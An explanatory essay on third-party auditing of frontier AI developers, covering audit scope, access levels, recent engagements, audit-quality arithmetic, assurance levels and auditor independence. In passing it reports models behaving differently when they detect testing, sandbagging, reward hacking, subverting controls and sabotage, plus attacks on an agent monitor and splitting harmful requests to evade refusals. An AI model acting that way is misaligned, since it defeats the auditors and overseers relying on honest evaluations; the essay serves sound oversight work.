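# Third-party auditing of frontier AI developers: how auditors are chosen, paid and held to a standard

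## What a third-party AI audit is and who carries one out

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside body checks the company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using information that the public does not have. Other industries have long relied on such audits. Accounting firms examine the books of listed companies, and testing laboratories certify toys and electrical goods before they go on sale. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI systems at or near the best current performance, have only begun to allow such audits. There is still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of these companies, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026).

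The case for auditing is that outsiders cannot fully check a developer's claims about its models. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and the risks it found. A reader cannot tell from the card how hard the testers tried, whether someone softened or dropped a bad result, or whether the tested version is the one customers now use. More disclosure would only partly help, because developers withhold, for good reason, details of how someone might use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, and some models run only inside the company that built them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that independent experts need to examine the confidential evidence and publish what they can about it. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that would perform such audits, so readers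 have reason to discount its support for auditing slightly, but its description of the problem is sound.

### Audits and their near relations

An audit compares how something performs with how it ought to perform. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, sets out the conventional division of audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks that a supplier has kept to a contract. For example, a public agency buying facial recognition software might check it for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body becomes involved specifically to carry out the audit, usually against standards set beforehand.

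The word "ostensibly" matters because third-party audits include very different arrangements. One of Raji and colleagues' examples is the 2018 study of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, which Facebook hired a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to carry out. Another is the US Food and Drug Administration examining a medical AI tool before it goes on sale. Raji and colleagues therefore use a separate term, external oversight, for scrutiny by people with no employment or contractual tie to the company. Most of the frontier AI work described below is third-party but not external in that sense, because the assessors work under agreements with the developer.

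Model evaluations, red-teaming and public scorecards are also called audits, but each falls short of one. A model evaluation measures a property of a system, such as how often it can write working code to break into a computer. Such a measurement is one part of an audit, which also needs criteria and a conclusion that other people can rely on. Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. A red team that succeeds has shown that a flaw exists, but one that fails has shown little, because the system may be capable of worse behaviour than the team found. Public scorecards, such as the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings, grade developers mostly on their published policies, and a grader who sees only a policy can't tell whether anyone follows it.

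Many large companies also have an internal audit team that is somewhat separate from the people who build the products. Brundage and colleagues do not consider such a team independent, citing the example of Boeing. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, US regulators let Boeing employees certify much of the aircraft on the government's behalf. In internal surveys, 39% of those employees reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

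Journalists and academics who test products from the outside are not auditors in the conventional sense, although they have sometimes found problems that official testers missed. The US standards institute NIST regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. It began measuring this after an outside project, Gender Shades, had exposed the problem, and found that some of the differences were as large as a hundredfold.

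### Why the whole company

Brundage and colleagues gave the name *frontier AI auditing* to third-party audits in which the auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and also evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Those standards may come from law, industry practice or the company's own policies. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The evaluation is needed because verifying a claim can reveal little about safety, for example if a company claims only to have thought about safety before a launch.

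The definition covers developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, mainly those that keep their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. The risks it covers are deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; systems acting in ways nobody intended; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

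Most outside testing so far has covered a single model shortly before release. An auditor who tests only that model can assess it correctly and still misjudge the company. A developer has many models at any one time, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and a clean result for the flagship doesn't cover them. Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same, for example when an engineer connects a new tool or loosens a filter. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one conversation may still help with it when the user splits the task into harmless-looking pieces. And if a company protects its weights badly, a thief can get the model without any of the safeguards on the public service. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

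On this view, the auditor has to examine three things together: the models and the software around them; the computing hardware and what the company uses it for; and governance, meaning who decides on a release and what happens when an employee objects. Hardware is included because unexplained use of computing power can point to an undisclosed training run.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, came to a similar view from experience. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, a hack of the model-sharing site that involved an OpenAI agent, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer for weeks or months, ideally with an employee's access. Apollo had a stake in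 the argument because it was preparing to offer embedded evaluation itself. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for similar breadth, including the right to investigate incidents of real-world harm and a company's training, deployment and oversight practices.

Nobody has yet done an audit this broad. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they defined it did not exist, and that they knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

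### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot reliably help an attacker carry out a novel cyberattack, and it brings in an auditor to check. The process below is the one Brundage and colleagues recommend, with notes on where current practice differs.

The company and the auditor first agree on the audit's scope: which claim, model versions and risks it will cover, and what it will leave out. A narrow scope is the easiest way for a company to pass an audit without learning or revealing anything, so the auditor should be free to widen it when something unexpected turns up. The protocol that OpenAI published in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also starts with scoping, under the heading "Scoping and iteration".

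The developer and auditor then agree a contract that sets out each side's duties, the confidentiality rules and what the auditor may publish. Developers have mostly negotiated these terms privately and case by case, though evaluators now have a first common standard, AEF-1. A careful auditor also writes down the planned tests and the criteria for passing them before seeing any results. Scientists call this pre-registration, and it makes it harder for either side to change the tests or criteria later.

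Auditors can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning. White-box access includes the weights. For the cyberattack claim, the auditor would also want internal test results, incident records, and a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, to see what an attacker could do after getting past them. The auditor may have to read the more sensitive material on the company's premises or on a company laptop. Outside testers have mostly had black-box access, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for days. They have also faced tight query limits and developers updating the model halfway through a test.

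During fieldwork, the auditor runs its own tests, repeats a sample of the company's, and checks that the model being tested is the one in use. It reads release checklists and decision records, and interviews staff about whether people follow the written procedure when a deadline is close. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that "these auditors need access to people, primarily," and that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none at all.

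The model's own behaviour can complicate the testing. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but auditors working inside a lab have reason to worry about them.

The auditor next shows the company its draft findings. The company can correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to the conclusions, and the auditor records the objections and how it handled them. Companies also want time to repair a flaw before it becomes public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this was one of OpenAI's requests to outside assessors in September 2026. The request is reasonable for a security hole that criminals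 could exploit, but harder to defend for a finding that is merely embarrassing. The parties need somebody who can settle disputes about whether a finding justifies a delay.

The final report describes what the audit covered and left out, the auditor's conclusions and reasoning, the recommended repairs, and how much confidence the reader should have. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of confidence, the AI Assurance Levels. The board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator get the full text. The public gets a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

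A change to the model or its safeguards can make an audit's conclusions out of date within days, so the report should state the conditions under which they stop being valid. Governance changes slowly, so reviewing it once or twice a year may be enough. A new release or a serious incident calls for a new review, and automatic monitoring has to cover day-to-day changes. This follow-up is the step furthest from present practice, since the assessments that Brundage and colleagues surveyed were one-off snapshots.

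### Who does the work

The best-known suppliers are small specialist organisations, most of them non-profits. METR tests how far models can act on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their users or scheme against their developers, and now also markets a monitoring product called Watcher. Transluce concentrates on methods that use a model's internal workings, and SecureBio on biological risks. There are also a few companies, such as Irregular, which focuses on security. These organisations know frontier models better than anyone else outside the developers, but their expertise is narrow, and little of it so far concerns governance or hardware.

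Governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, with deeper access than most private testers get. They found problems that the developers then fixed. Governments tend to publish little about such tests, though the UK institute is a partial exception, and they struggle to match industry pay.

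Security firms and accountants make up a much larger pool. Some frontier developers already use penetration testers, who break into a company's systems with its permission, and firms that certify compliance with general security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Both have less experience with problems specific to AI, such as protecting model weights. Accounting firms have the staff and the rigor with evidence that a large audit needs, but would have to bring in technical expertise. Brundage and colleagues expect mixed teams, in which a lead auditor hires specialists and takes responsibility for the result. Chiodo argues that such a team needs a counterpart for every role on the development side, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

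The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US non-profit think tank that aims to make third-party auditing of frontier developers "effective and universal". Miles Brundage, who previously worked at OpenAI, co-founded it in 2025 and introduced it publicly in *The Launch of AVERI*, together with the auditing paper. AVERI works on standards, tools and policy. It plans a few pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor, so it does not quite belong on this list. Its funders include philanthropic organisations, an AI insurance company and some current and former employees of frontier developers, and no single donor provides most of its money.

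In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that "only a few hundred" full-time specialists in frontier AI could do this work, including those at government institutes. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff, METR had between 21 and 50 people, and Apollo had 15 to 20. The estimate of a few hundred is now eleven months old and probably somewhat low. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that membership of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has risen from eight at its founding in December 2025 to twelve. That is weak evidence of growth in staff, since the members include think tanks and university groups.

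Demand for AI audits has almost certainly grown faster than the supply of qualified auditors. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that advocates of mandatory audits worry there are too few qualified people to staff them. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one.

### Three recent engagements

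In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage the work people gave them. METR saw the company's methods, its test results, information about how it deployed the models, and descriptions of the safeguards. It also read an unredacted safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first real audits of a frontier developer, at the lowest of their four grades. The review covered Anthropic's case about particular models and largely left out how the company runs itself.

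The two newer examples both come from OpenAI, which in November 2026 announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice a model's reasoning about doing so. They have "scoped" access to training, evaluations and the models that OpenAI uses internally. Apollo plans to publish reports and has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The four areas it lists do not include the security of OpenAI's weights or customers' misuse of its models. The work will run into 2027, so there are no findings to judge yet.

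Transluce's assignment is shorter and narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, the tests meant to catch behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Transluce will assess whether those tests are broad enough and good enough, and will report to OpenAI and the public. This is close to what a financial auditor does with a client's internal checks. But the review covers only one set of tests, and a favourable report would not show whether OpenAI acts on what the tests find.

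Both pilots fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports this complaint from many safety researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that OpenAI had broken its promise but still welcomed the pilots, because they were voluntary and the partners were credible. That seems the fairer reading. Measured against the definition of frontier AI auditing, the pilots are deep assessments of one family of risks by outsiders with real access, but they leave most of the company unexamined.

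Shortly before Altman's pledge, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a wider one. Embedded evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. The objection about staffing is hard to dismiss, since Irwin reported that six METR staff were to receive employee-like access, roughly an eighth to a quarter of the staff METR had in January.

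The shortage of auditors is about to matter more, because SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The agreement is a voluntary accord with the White House, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A team of six at each company would take 36 people, about twice as many as Apollo employed in January and possibly more than METR did.

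## What makes an audit good

Accounting researchers still disagree about what a good audit is, but many of them start from a definition that is 45 years old. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined it as a joint probability: the chance that an auditor will both find a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. In an AI audit, the breach would be a serious safety or security problem, such as a safeguard that attackers can easily get around, or a server from which a thief could copy the model's weights. The definition splits into two factors:

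audit quality = P(find) × P(report | found)

P(find) is the chance that the auditor discovers a serious problem that exists. It depends on the auditor's competence and access, the scope of the audit, and whether the tests are valid. P(report | found) is the chance that the auditor reports such a problem after finding it. This depends mostly on independence, since an auditor who stands to lose from reporting bad news may soften it or leave it out.

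Suppose that 30 out of 100 developers have a serious hidden problem, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. An auditor that finds 60% of the problems and reports 90% of those it finds has an audit quality of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it reports about 16 of the 30 problems. The other 14 or so developers with a problem get a clean report, as do the 70 without one. A developer with a clean report therefore still has about a 16.5% chance of having a serious problem.

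An auditor that finds 90% of the problems but reports only half of those it finds has an audit quality of 0.45, and the chance of a serious problem after a clean report is about 19%. Although this auditor is more skilled than the previous one, its clean report gives less assurance. If it reported 90% of the problems it found, the chance would fall to about 7.5%. In general, if p is the share of developers with a serious problem and q is audit quality, the chance of a problem after a clean report is p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

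Because the factors multiply, improving the weaker one usually raises audit quality more. For the more skilled auditor, reporting 60% of its findings instead of 50% would raise audit quality by 0.09, while finding every problem instead of 90% of them would raise it by only 0.05.

In practice, the factors are less separate than this arithmetic implies. An auditor who does not want to report bad news has a reason not to look hard for it, since they won't have to suppress problems they never find. Missed problems can then look like the result of poor skill when the cause is a lack of independence.

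The definition also ignores false alarms. An auditor that condemned every developer would score a perfect 1, but its reports would be useless. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) starts from the purpose of a financial audit, which is to give confidence that a company's accounts are fair, and defines quality in terms of accuracy, so a false alarm counts against the auditor too. False alarms matter in AI because a wrong finding could delay a harmless product and give developers an excuse to ignore the next finding. Missed problems are probably the greater danger for now, though, because nobody contests a clean report the way a developer can contest a false alarm.

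### Audit quality, reputation and safety

The quality of an audit doesn't depend on how safe the developer is. Imagine a weak auditor, with an audit quality of 0.2, whose clients are careful, so that only 5% have a serious problem. A clean report lowers the estimated chance of a problem from 5% to about 4%. An excellent auditor, with an audit quality of 0.8, has riskier clients, 30% of whom have a serious problem. Its clean report lowers the estimated chance from 30% to about 8%, a drop of almost three quarters. The weak auditor's clients are safer only because they were safer to begin with, and readers learn much more from the excellent auditor's report.

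An auditor's good record may reflect its clients more than its work. In *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?*, Minutti-Meza (2010) compared financial auditors who specialise in an industry with those who don't. When he matched their clients by industry, size and performance, he found no significant difference in audit quality.

Reputation is what people believe about an auditor's quality, which can differ from its actual quality. Suppose readers think the skilled auditor above reports 90% of what it finds, when it really reports half. They will estimate the risk after a clean report at 7.5%, when it is 19%. This kind of mistake is easy to make because outsiders rarely learn about findings an auditor left out, even though its published methods and the backgrounds of its staff give some idea of its skill.

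A good auditor can give a clean report to a developer that later has an incident. Even the auditor with 90% on both counts would give clean reports to several developers with serious problems in every hundred it examined. To judge the audit, an investigator would have to ask whether the problem existed at the time, whether it was within the audit's scope, whether the auditor could have seen evidence of it, and whether someone changed the system afterwards.

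In financial auditing, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of listed companies, sends experienced former auditors to inspect individual audits. The accounting researcher Aobdia argues that their findings are a precise measure of a poor audit process, because they concern only whether the audit team did its job and not the state of the client's accounts.

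### Access, scope and valid tests

Most practical difficulties in AI auditing concern P(find). The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists skills and access to information among the main challenges for the assurance market, alongside quality and innovation.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar risk assessments, or as its senior alignment researchers. They should also get anything else they ask for, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors need enough computing power to run and repeat tests, quick answers to follow-up questions and, for some claims, the ability to modify the model by further training. They also want to stop developers from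 watching the auditor's tests, because a developer that has seen the tests can train its next model to pass them.

Two engagements in 2026 show how much the terms of access vary. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. These limits would have lowered P(find) for any auditor, however skilled and independent.

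An auditor who could not examine something should say so and decline to give a conclusion on it. The worked example left out this option, allowing only a reported problem or a clean report. Brundage and colleagues go further when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They want the auditor to treat the refusal as evidence against the company (an "adverse inference"), and they cite existing financial auditing standards as a precedent.

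A developer's refusal to give auditors access is strong evidence of a problem only if developers without one rarely refuse. Suppose 30% of developers have a serious problem, and half of those refuse access to some critical system, compared with 10% of the rest. A refusal then raises the chance of a problem from 30% to 68%. But if 40% of the rest also refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets or comply with export controls, the chance rises only to 35%. Auditors should therefore find out why a company refused before drawing conclusions, and both sides need an arbitrator to settle disagreements.

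A narrow scope can do as much damage as a refusal, and it is harder to notice. Suppose an audit's scope covers only a third of the serious problems a developer might have, and the auditor finds 90% of the problems within that scope and reports 90% of those. The audit quality for the company as a whole is then 0.27, and a clean report lowers the estimated risk only from 30% to 24%. The auditor did nothing wrong, and this could fairly be called a good audit of a small area, as long as nobody presents it as an audit of the whole developer.

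New York City offers a warning. In 2021 it passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour in any meaningful way, according to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). (CDT is the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit.)

Finally, the tests have to be valid. A test has construct validity if it measures the property the auditor is interested in, and ecological validity if its conditions resemble real use. A multiple-choice exam in virology, for instance, might measure a model's memory for facts when the auditor wants to know whether it could guide a novice through laboratory work. Even a well-designed test can give a false result if the auditor doesn't know how to bring out the model's full abilities, or tries only weak attacks on its safeguards.

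The hardest problem is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Models might also deliberately underperform, known as sandbagging, for example to stay below a threshold that would trigger stricter safeguards. Transluce found that models adapt to whoever seems to be asking, so this worry is not just theoretical. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. In newer models "that's actually no longer visible", Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko. He added that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

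Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't let an auditor anticipate new problems. Auditors will need both these samples and tests for dangers that have not yet arisen. They will also need to look inside the model for signs that it is holding back during tests. Until those methods improve, even a competent and independent auditor with full access may be unlikely to find behaviour that a model hides during tests. A second auditor using similar tests would probably miss it too.

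### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ so much in depth that readers need to know how much confidence each one can give. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose do the same for frontier AI. A level describes the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. The table summarises what each level involves. Its costs are the paper's estimates, made "with very high uncertainty".

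| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through black-box access, with some safety filters on or off; a limited amount of non-public information about that system | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Key systems through gray-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
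| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models through white-box access; training data; live monitoring; any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and some other industries would not count this as an audit. The auditor can detect dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor would probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, a written procedure that staff ignore, or anything the company deliberately hid.

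At AAL-2, the auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It checks most or all of the company's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe). It repeats some of the company's own tests, which can expose a company that published only its favourable results. It also compares statistical "signatures" of models to confirm that customers are using the version that was tested. Such an audit should catch negligence and sloppiness, but it assumes that the areas sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. It would probably miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

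AAL-3 mostly drops the assumption that the company is honest. Everything the company does is in scope by default, and the auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor could also account for the company's computing power to confirm that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. An AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment, but not a conspiracy among several parties, tampered hardware, or an attack on the monitoring equipment. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

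AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and could be used to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would work in parallel. They would take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn a bounty for revealing unaccounted-for computing power. The remaining risks would be evasion techniques nobody had thought of and unknown flaws in long-trusted cryptography.

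The higher levels also demand more independence, so they should raise both factors in DeAngelo's definition. AAL-1 requires only standard disclosures of conflicts of interest, while AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

Auditors can't start at the highest levels, for both technical and organisational reasons. Accounting for all of a company's computing power is hard to do well, and AAL-4 needs hardware that can prove what it has been running. Developers also need ways to give auditors access to their most valuable secrets without risking a leak. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tested one such method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. On the organisational side, AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors, each engaged for years, and an oversight body that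 can inspect their work. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that someone set up an accreditation programme and such a body.

They therefore suggested AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, the last two only if significant investment began soon. This timeline now looks optimistic. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, one of the deepest engagements so far, is as long as an AAL-2 audit but covers only one family of risks. The industry seems unlikely to get from there to AAL-3 within a few months.

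### Ways to measure quality

Nobody can observe P(find) or P(report | found) directly, so comparing auditors requires indirect measures. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, tested which of 14 measures commonly used by accounting researchers predicted the six most common complaints against auditors. They took the complaints from detailed allegations in US enforcement actions involving 141 companies and lawsuits involving 153. Auditors were accused of failing to gather enough sound evidence in 200 cases and of lacking independence in 122, so the allegations concern both factors in the definition. Nearly all the cases were settled, so the allegations were not proven.

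**Staff credentials** are the easiest measure to check. Christensen et al. (2016) surveyed investors and auditors, and both groups thought an auditor's characteristics might matter most for audit quality. AI auditing has few credentials to check yet. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, which supporters of professional standards hope to change. But the evidence that expertise leads to better audits is mixed. Rajgopal and colleagues found that auditors who specialised in an industry within their city faced five of the six complaints less often, whereas Minutti-Meza found that specialists had no advantage when clients were comparable. Credentials help keep out people who plainly can't do the work, but they don't show whether a qualified auditor will report what it finds.

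Hours measure effort, and researchers often use fees as a stand-in. Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, found that auditors who generally charge a premium do better audits, but found no evidence of better work when a client paid unusually high fees for a particular engagement. For AI audits, hours would be a poor measure on their own, since an auditor can spend weeks waiting for access or reading documents that don't matter. A very low number is still informative, because six days is not long enough to understand a frontier developer.

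**Reproducible methods** are more promising. If an auditor records its procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning, another auditor with the same access can repeat the key steps and check the conclusions. This exposes careless work and makes it risky to leave a finding out of the report when it remains in the files. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing the questions would spoil the test, and in biology the answers may be dangerous. Reproducing a result also doesn't show that the test was a good one.

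A related measure is **agreement between auditors** who have the same evidence, which statisticians call inter-rater reliability. If two competent teams read the same files and reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them is wrong, or the criteria are too vague to support a conclusion. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both teams may miss the same problem, such as the model recognising a test. Rewarding agreement for its own sake would also give auditors a reason to copy one another. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to bring in several evaluation organisations and encourage them to publish where they differ, which seems better.

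The remaining measure is **problems that an auditor missed and someone later found**. In accounting, this is the best of the common measures. Companies sometimes have to restate, or correct, accounts that an auditor has already approved. Rajgopal and colleagues found that these restatements consistently predicted all six complaints. The investors and auditors whom Christensen et al. surveyed also saw restatements as the most readily available sign of a poor audit.

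AI has no equivalent of a restatement so far, and the disasters that audits are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose two auditors each examine 20 developers a year, which is generous, and that 30% of developers have a serious problem, as before. One auditor has an audit quality of 0.54 and the other has half that. Each year the better one leaves about 2.8 serious problems unreported and the worse one about 4.4. If each of these problems has a 2% chance of causing a visible disaster within the year, the better auditor will have a disaster among its clients about once every 18 years and the worse one about once every 11. It would take decades to tell them apart, and by then their staff and the technology would have changed. Smaller failures are more frequent, so it would make more sense to track security holes, near misses and incorrect statements in system cards that come to light after a clean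 report. Even then, an auditor with careless clients would look worse than it is.

None of these measures is enough on its own to rank auditors. Reproducible records are probably the best place to start, because without them nobody can compare auditors' conclusions or work out why an auditor missed something.

### Box-ticking and the pace of AI

Sceptics fear that audits will turn into box-ticking, in which auditors check whether a company has the right documents but not whether it is safe. Brundage and colleagues take this risk seriously and connect it to Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and lose sight of what it was for. For instance, if a standard required models to refuse 99% of the harmful requests on a fixed list, a developer could train its model on that list. This would raise the model's score, but criminals could still get its help by rephrasing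 their requests.

Standards could also become outdated, because standards bodies often take years to update them and AI can change substantially in months. An auditor could then follow the current standard perfectly and still not test for newer dangers.

Brundage and colleagues' main reply is to fix the goals of an audit and leave the methods flexible, much as the PCAOB sets general principles for what an audit should achieve. Auditors would choose their own metrics, decide what counts as a failure and keep some tests secret, so that developers have no fixed list of tests to train on. This helps, but the more discretion auditors have, the easier it is for a lazy one to cut corners or for a developer to find a lenient one.

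A few fixed requirements can also be useful in an audit. CDT (2025) says that assessments against a defined standard can be very effective at prompting action, such as required repairs or keeping a product off the market. A vague report that a developer's culture seems poor is easier to ignore. CDT also sees a role for in-depth investigations of specific harms, partly because they can show when established methods fall short. An audit could therefore combine a short list of fixed requirements with time for the auditor to follow up anything that looks wrong.

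The best reply to the worry about speed is to put a time limit on findings. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower grade automatically if the conditions stated in the audit report no longer hold, and to stay that way until the auditor has reviewed the change. Information security certificates and aviation approvals already work roughly this way. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay in place continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents, only as a stopgap.

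Expiry dates would stop developers from relying on old audits, though they would not make audits better at finding problems. It is harder to decide which changes to a developer's models or safeguards should cancel a certificate early. Accountants have thresholds for how large an error must be to count as material, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. If every small update cancelled a certificate, auditors would never finish, but if only a new flagship model did, a developer could loosen its safeguards for months under a valid certificate. A fixed expiry date would at least limit how long a certificate stayed valid after an important change that the rules had missed.

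CDT thinks a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its conditions for effective assessment follow from these three risks. The first two are largely questions of scope, and auditors can help address them by refusing engagements that are too narrow. The third is harder for auditors to fix, because a company that passes even a shallow audit can cite it in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. A weak audit may therefore benefit the company more than no audit.

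## Independence and conflicts of interest

Auditor independence means freedom from financial, personal and political ties that could bias an auditor's findings. Accountants distinguish two kinds. An auditor is independent in fact if no such tie influences what it looks for, concludes or reports. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about all its ties would still trust the report.

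Nobody can directly observe whether an auditor is independent in fact, so rules mostly deal with the appearance of independence. An auditor may report honestly on a client whose shares it owns, or go easy on people it likes despite having no ties to the client. Under METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff are asked to write down the full details of a potential conflict, imagine METR publishing them, and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment".

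Appearance matters even when the auditor is honest. If readers wrongly suspect a skilled auditor of hiding half of what it finds, they will estimate the risk after a clean report at 19% when it is really 7.5%, so the audit reassures them only about half as much as it should.

### Dependence on one client's fees

An auditor that earns much of its income from one developer can't afford to lose that client, and both sides know this even if the developer never threatens to leave. Paying the same fee whatever the result does not solve the problem because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the auditor may still believe that its next contract depends on a favourable report.

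Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. Suppose an AI auditor has k frontier clients that each pay a fee f, and earns R from other work. Each client's share of its income is f / (kf + R). To keep that share at or below a cap c, the auditor needs

R ≥ f(1/c − k)

If one auditor worked for all six companies in the White House accord at equal fees and had no other income, it would get 16.7% of its income from each, more than either cap allows. It would need seven clients paying equal fees to meet the 15% cap and ten to meet the 10% cap. If three auditors split the six companies equally, each would have two clients and get half its income from each. At $1 million per audit, the bottom of the estimated range for AAL-2, each auditor would need $8 million a year from other work to meet the 10% cap.

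A large accounting firm could easily meet the cap on the share of income from any one client, but most specialist evaluators could not, so a strict cap would push audits towards firms that know less about frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher threshold, and note that auditors could also earn money from companies that don't develop frontier models. Until someone sets a threshold, auditors could at least publish each client's share of their income.

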